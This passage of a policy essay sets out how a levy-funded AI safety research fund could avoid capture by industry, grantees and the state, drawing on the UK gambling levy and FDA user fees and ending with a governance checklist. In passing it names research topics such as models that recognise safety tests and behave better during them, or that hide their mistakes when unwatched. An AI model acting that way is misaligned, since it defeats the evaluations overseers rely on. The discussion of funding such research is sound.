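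Fixing the research share in advance keeps that money from going to treatment. If the shares were set each year, treatment would usually win out because patients are waiting for it, as medical care did in California. It is too early to know whether the levy will produce better research. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review of British studies, suggests only that places with gambling levies or earmarked taxes, such as Australia, may have produced more research on treatment.

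### How industry influence can persist

The new system drew criticism within months. In June 2025 UKRI advertised an initial £10 million for the evidence center. According to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025), applicants had to partner with organizations outside universities, and the call named industry as one kind of partner. Critics also disliked the research themes. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, said the industry had always been comfortable with studies that look for the cause of harm in individual gamblers rather than in advertising and addictive products.

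UKRI updated the call seven times. It explained that "industry" meant businesses of any kind, that nobody had to work with gambling companies, and that it would allow such work only for limited purposes. UKRI also bars companies that pay the levy from hosting awards or receiving funding, and it asks applicants to discuss any industry involvement with it before they apply. The first awards partly answer the critics, since the projects that UKRI lists include reviews of marketing restrictions and sports sponsorship as well as relapse and diagnosis.

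No gambling company had a vote on any of this. The dispute was over a partnership requirement and a list of research themes, and an AI fund's requirements and themes could cause similar problems. For example, a call for research on criminal misuse and user education would suit developers better than one on whether competition leads them to cut safety tests short.

Some academics also wanted UKRI to exclude, for three to five years, researchers who had recently taken industry-linked money. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that it was hard to think of any gambling researcher who had never had GambleAware funding. A similar ban in AI safety would exclude many of the best reviewers, because many people in the field have worked for a developer or taken a grant from one.

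Share ownership is a better test for conflicts of interest. A former Anthropic employee who still holds $2 million of its stock has much more at stake in a study that might embarrass the company than one who has sold everything. The fund could require reviewers to sell their AI shares and to stay out of decisions about any developer that employed them in the past three years.

### Drug companies' fees and the FDA

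The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on the companies it regulates far more than a grant program would. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of reviewing new medicines, and in return the FDA has committed to deadlines for its decisions. Industry funding rose from 27 percent of the FDA's budget for scientific reviews of drugs in 1993 to 75 percent in 2017, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. According to American Action Forum, the law lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress maintains a baseline of public funding, but this requirement did not stop the industry's share from growing.

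Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate in private over how the agency will use the money, then send Congress a letter of commitments. The FDA's (2026) minutes of a January 2026 session list people from Eli Lilly, Bayer, Vertex and Alkermes on the industry's side. The FDA published the latest draft letter, which covers 2028 to 2032, in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees if Congress doesn't renew the current law before it expires in September 2027, as the biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) points out. This gives the agency a strong reason to reach a deal.

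The FDA also meets patient groups, consumer groups and academics during the negotiations. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 of the 54 attendees checked in the most recent completed round had ties to the drug industry. The count included financial, leadership and collaborative ties, so a patient charity with one company grant could qualify. Even so, the public side of the process did little to balance the industry side.

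The fees made reviews faster. Approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues' *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* attributes about two-thirds of the drop to the fee laws. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues' *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005) estimates that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe took away at most 56,000.

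Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found that FDA drug approvals bunched up in the two months before deadlines set by Congress, the Harvard News Office (2008) reported. Of the 97 drugs approved in that window, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter cautioned that nobody could tell whether an extra two months would have changed the outcome for any particular drug.

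The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, a senior official said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, but in Carpenter's data fewer than a third did. A 2012 paper by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

The estimate of life-years is also fragile. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx, a painkiller the FDA approved in 1999, had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 percent of those patients died, which is the national rate for such cases, and each death took away 16 years of life, the loss from Vioxx alone was more than 600,000 life-years, over ten times Philipson and colleagues' upper limit for all the unsafe drugs.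 But the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without the fees.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of depending on industry money. The fees arrived with deadlines and more staff, and the deadlines may explain both the faster approvals and any rushed ones. An AI safety fund can avoid the problem of dependence by keeping grantmaking separate from decisions about which models developers may release. A developer then gains little by threatening the grantmaker's budget. The research goals should also stay out of negotiations over renewing the levy, since developers could otherwise offer their support in exchange for an agenda that suits them.

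### Four bodies that could spend the money

A government institute could award the grants. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models under agreements with developers. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant program that began with £15 million from several governments, foundations and companies, including Anthropic. An institute like this knows the technology and does not answer to developers, but ministers can change its priorities. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Faivre and Cen write that governments often struggle to compete with companies for AI talent. Levy money could fund higher salaries, but only if civil service pay rules allowed them.

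A research council such as UKRI has long experience of peer review and some protection from ministers, but it is slower. UKRI advertised the gambling evidence center in June 2025 and expected to launch it the following April. In that time, the model an AI project was designed to study might become obsolete. A council also has no frontier models to offer researchers.

An independent foundation can hire at market salaries and decide in weeks. When Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical AI safety research in 2025, applicants needed to write only 300 words to start. But researchers distrusted GambleAware, even though it was a charity, because the gambling industry could stop donating. A foundation that received levy income automatically, as PCORI does, would avoid that problem. Its research could still be too narrow if a small board of like-minded people spent years funding its favorite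 theory.

A pooled fund run by the developers would know the models best and could give researchers access to them fastest. The AI Safety Fund shows that such a fund will pay outside researchers. But the developers share an interest in avoiding research that leads to stricter laws, and a compulsory levy would force the public's representatives to trust them with far more money.

| | Independence | Technical skill | Access to frontier models | Speed |
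|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | From developers but not from ministers | High if it can pay enough | Good, but often at developers' discretion | Months |
| Research council | Fairly strong from both | Broad, with few frontier specialists | None of its own | Up to a year |
| Independent foundation | Strong if its income is automatic and its board is not the industry's | High | By agreement | Weeks |
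| Developers' pooled body | Weak | Very high | Best | Weeks |

An independent foundation is the best choice to award most of the grants, mainly because it can act quickly and fund work that levy payers and ministers dislike. Even without a vote on grants, a developer could stop a project critical of it by refusing to share a model. The law should therefore require every developer that pays the levy to give grantees access on equal terms, with the government institute checking security and settling disputes. Developers could publicly advise on research priorities but should not choose projects or receive grants.

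Setting up a foundation takes time, so a research council could make the first year's awards. Britain's new gambling levy system was so slow to award money for prevention and treatment that by March 2026 the government had set up a three-month emergency fund for charities that had relied on voluntary contributions, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). Philanthropists who now fund AI safety might likewise withdraw when a levy starts, months before the first grants arrive.

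### What counts as safety research

Some safety research also makes models more capable, such as training a model to detect its own mistakes. Regulators can use a test of whether AI systems can carry out long research projects as a warning about automated AI research, but developers can use the same test as a training target. A fund that refused every project with a possible use in capability research would have to refuse much of safety research.

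One solution is a list of eligible topics. It tells applicants what qualifies and leaves officials little room for favoritism, and a statute needs some boundaries to satisfy the courts. But lists go out of date. One written in 2020 would probably have left out research on models that recognize a safety test and behave better during it. A list can also be so broad that it excludes nothing. UKRI's list of gambling research topics contains the words "including (but not limited to)", and the first reviews range from cryptocurrency to sleep in early life. That breadth makes sense in a neglected field, but an equally open list for AI would admit a lot of ordinary product research.

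Expert reviewers can judge each project by its likely effects, although they will disagree. If a project would halve the rate at which models hide their mistakes but speed up capability research by 1 percent, one reviewer might consider that an excellent trade and another might refuse to fund it. Whether a developer would pay for the work anyway is a more concrete question for them to debate. For example, a developer has little reason to pay for a public study of whether its models behave worse when nobody seems to be watching.

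Compulsory publication requires the least judgment, but it works differently for a fund than for a company. The AI Futures Project's publication rule discourages developers from passing off capability work as safety research, because they would have to give away the results. It would not discourage a university team, which wants to publish and has no product to protect. The team could spend a safety grant on a faster way to train models and publish the method, which would make every developer more capable. A publication rule would therefore let everyone use the findings a fund pays for, but it would not screen out the wrong projects.

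The fund could therefore use a short list of exclusions to rule out work whose main result would be a more capable model, and let reviewers choose among the rest. Grantees would publish by default, but a panel with no stake in the project would decide whether a finding was too dangerous to release in full. Two years after each project ended, an auditor could check who had used the results and for what. If developers had built most of the projects one reviewer favored into their products and no outside safety test had changed, the fund would have evidence that its judgment was poor.

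### Capture by grantees and by the state

Researchers can capture a fund even without the industry's help. At least two of the 17 authors who called for a gambling levy in 2022 later led projects that the levy paid for, and one of them led four. This overlap shows how few people a new fund may have to choose from, both as applicants and as reviewers. It is not evidence of favoritism, since in a small field the people who see the gaps in knowledge are often the best qualified to fill them.

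AI safety has the same problem. Reviewers will often have written papers with the applicants, and they may favor the methods they built their careers on. A laboratory that has spent five years on one way of reading a model's internal workings has little reason to announce that the method does not work, and it has reason to describe the danger from AI as growing whenever its grant is up for renewal. The fund could pay other teams to repeat important experiments, bring in reviewers from computer security and statistics, and reserve perhaps a fifth of the money for people it has never funded.

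Government influence is harder to remove, because a government has to create the levy. In Britain, the culture department and the Treasury must approve how the gambling levy's money is divided, according to SBC News' *DCMS updates governance remit of new UK gambling levy* (2025). The board that oversees the system consists of government officials, and the culture department's director of sport and gambling chairs it, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025). These arrangements exclude gambling companies, but the government that controls the levy also wants the gambling industry to grow.

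Independent research does not oblige such a government to act. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (September 2026) recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising and accepted that it would shrink the industry. The report described ministers' reluctance to reduce advertising as a "self-imposed" limit on their ability to reduce harm. The levy probably has little to do with that reluctance, since it raises about £120 million a year, while ordinary gambling taxes raise roughly £3.5 billion and the industry employs people in many constituencies.

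A research levy on AI would be just as small a part of public revenue, so it would give a finance minister little reason to protect developers. The Sanders fund, or any tax that paid for household benefits, would give a much stronger reason. But the research body could come to depend on the industry even if the government did not. If a new safety rule reduced AI sales by a fifth, a fund that received $1.21 billion a year from a 1 percent levy would lose about $240 million a year, so its director would have a reason to advise against the rule. A fixed multi-year budget with a reserve would remove most of that temptation.

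### A checklist for the spending body

| Area | Rule | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Scientific bodies nominate the board. Members serve single six-year terms that end in different years, and ministers can remove them only for misconduct. | Several members leave soon after an election, or take jobs with developers within a year. |
| Conflicts of interest | Board members and reviewers own no AI shares, take no money from payers and stay out of decisions about recent employers, co-authors and students. | Reviewers rarely declare a conflict, although most of them know the applicants. |
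| Publication | Grantees publish all results within six months, including failures. An outside panel approves any exception and gives its reasons. | Failed experiments never appear, or most of the withheld papers concern the same developer. |
| Audit | An outside auditor checks a random sample of projects every year, reports who won the money and traces who used the findings. | The report arrives late, or the same few laboratories win most of the money year after year. |
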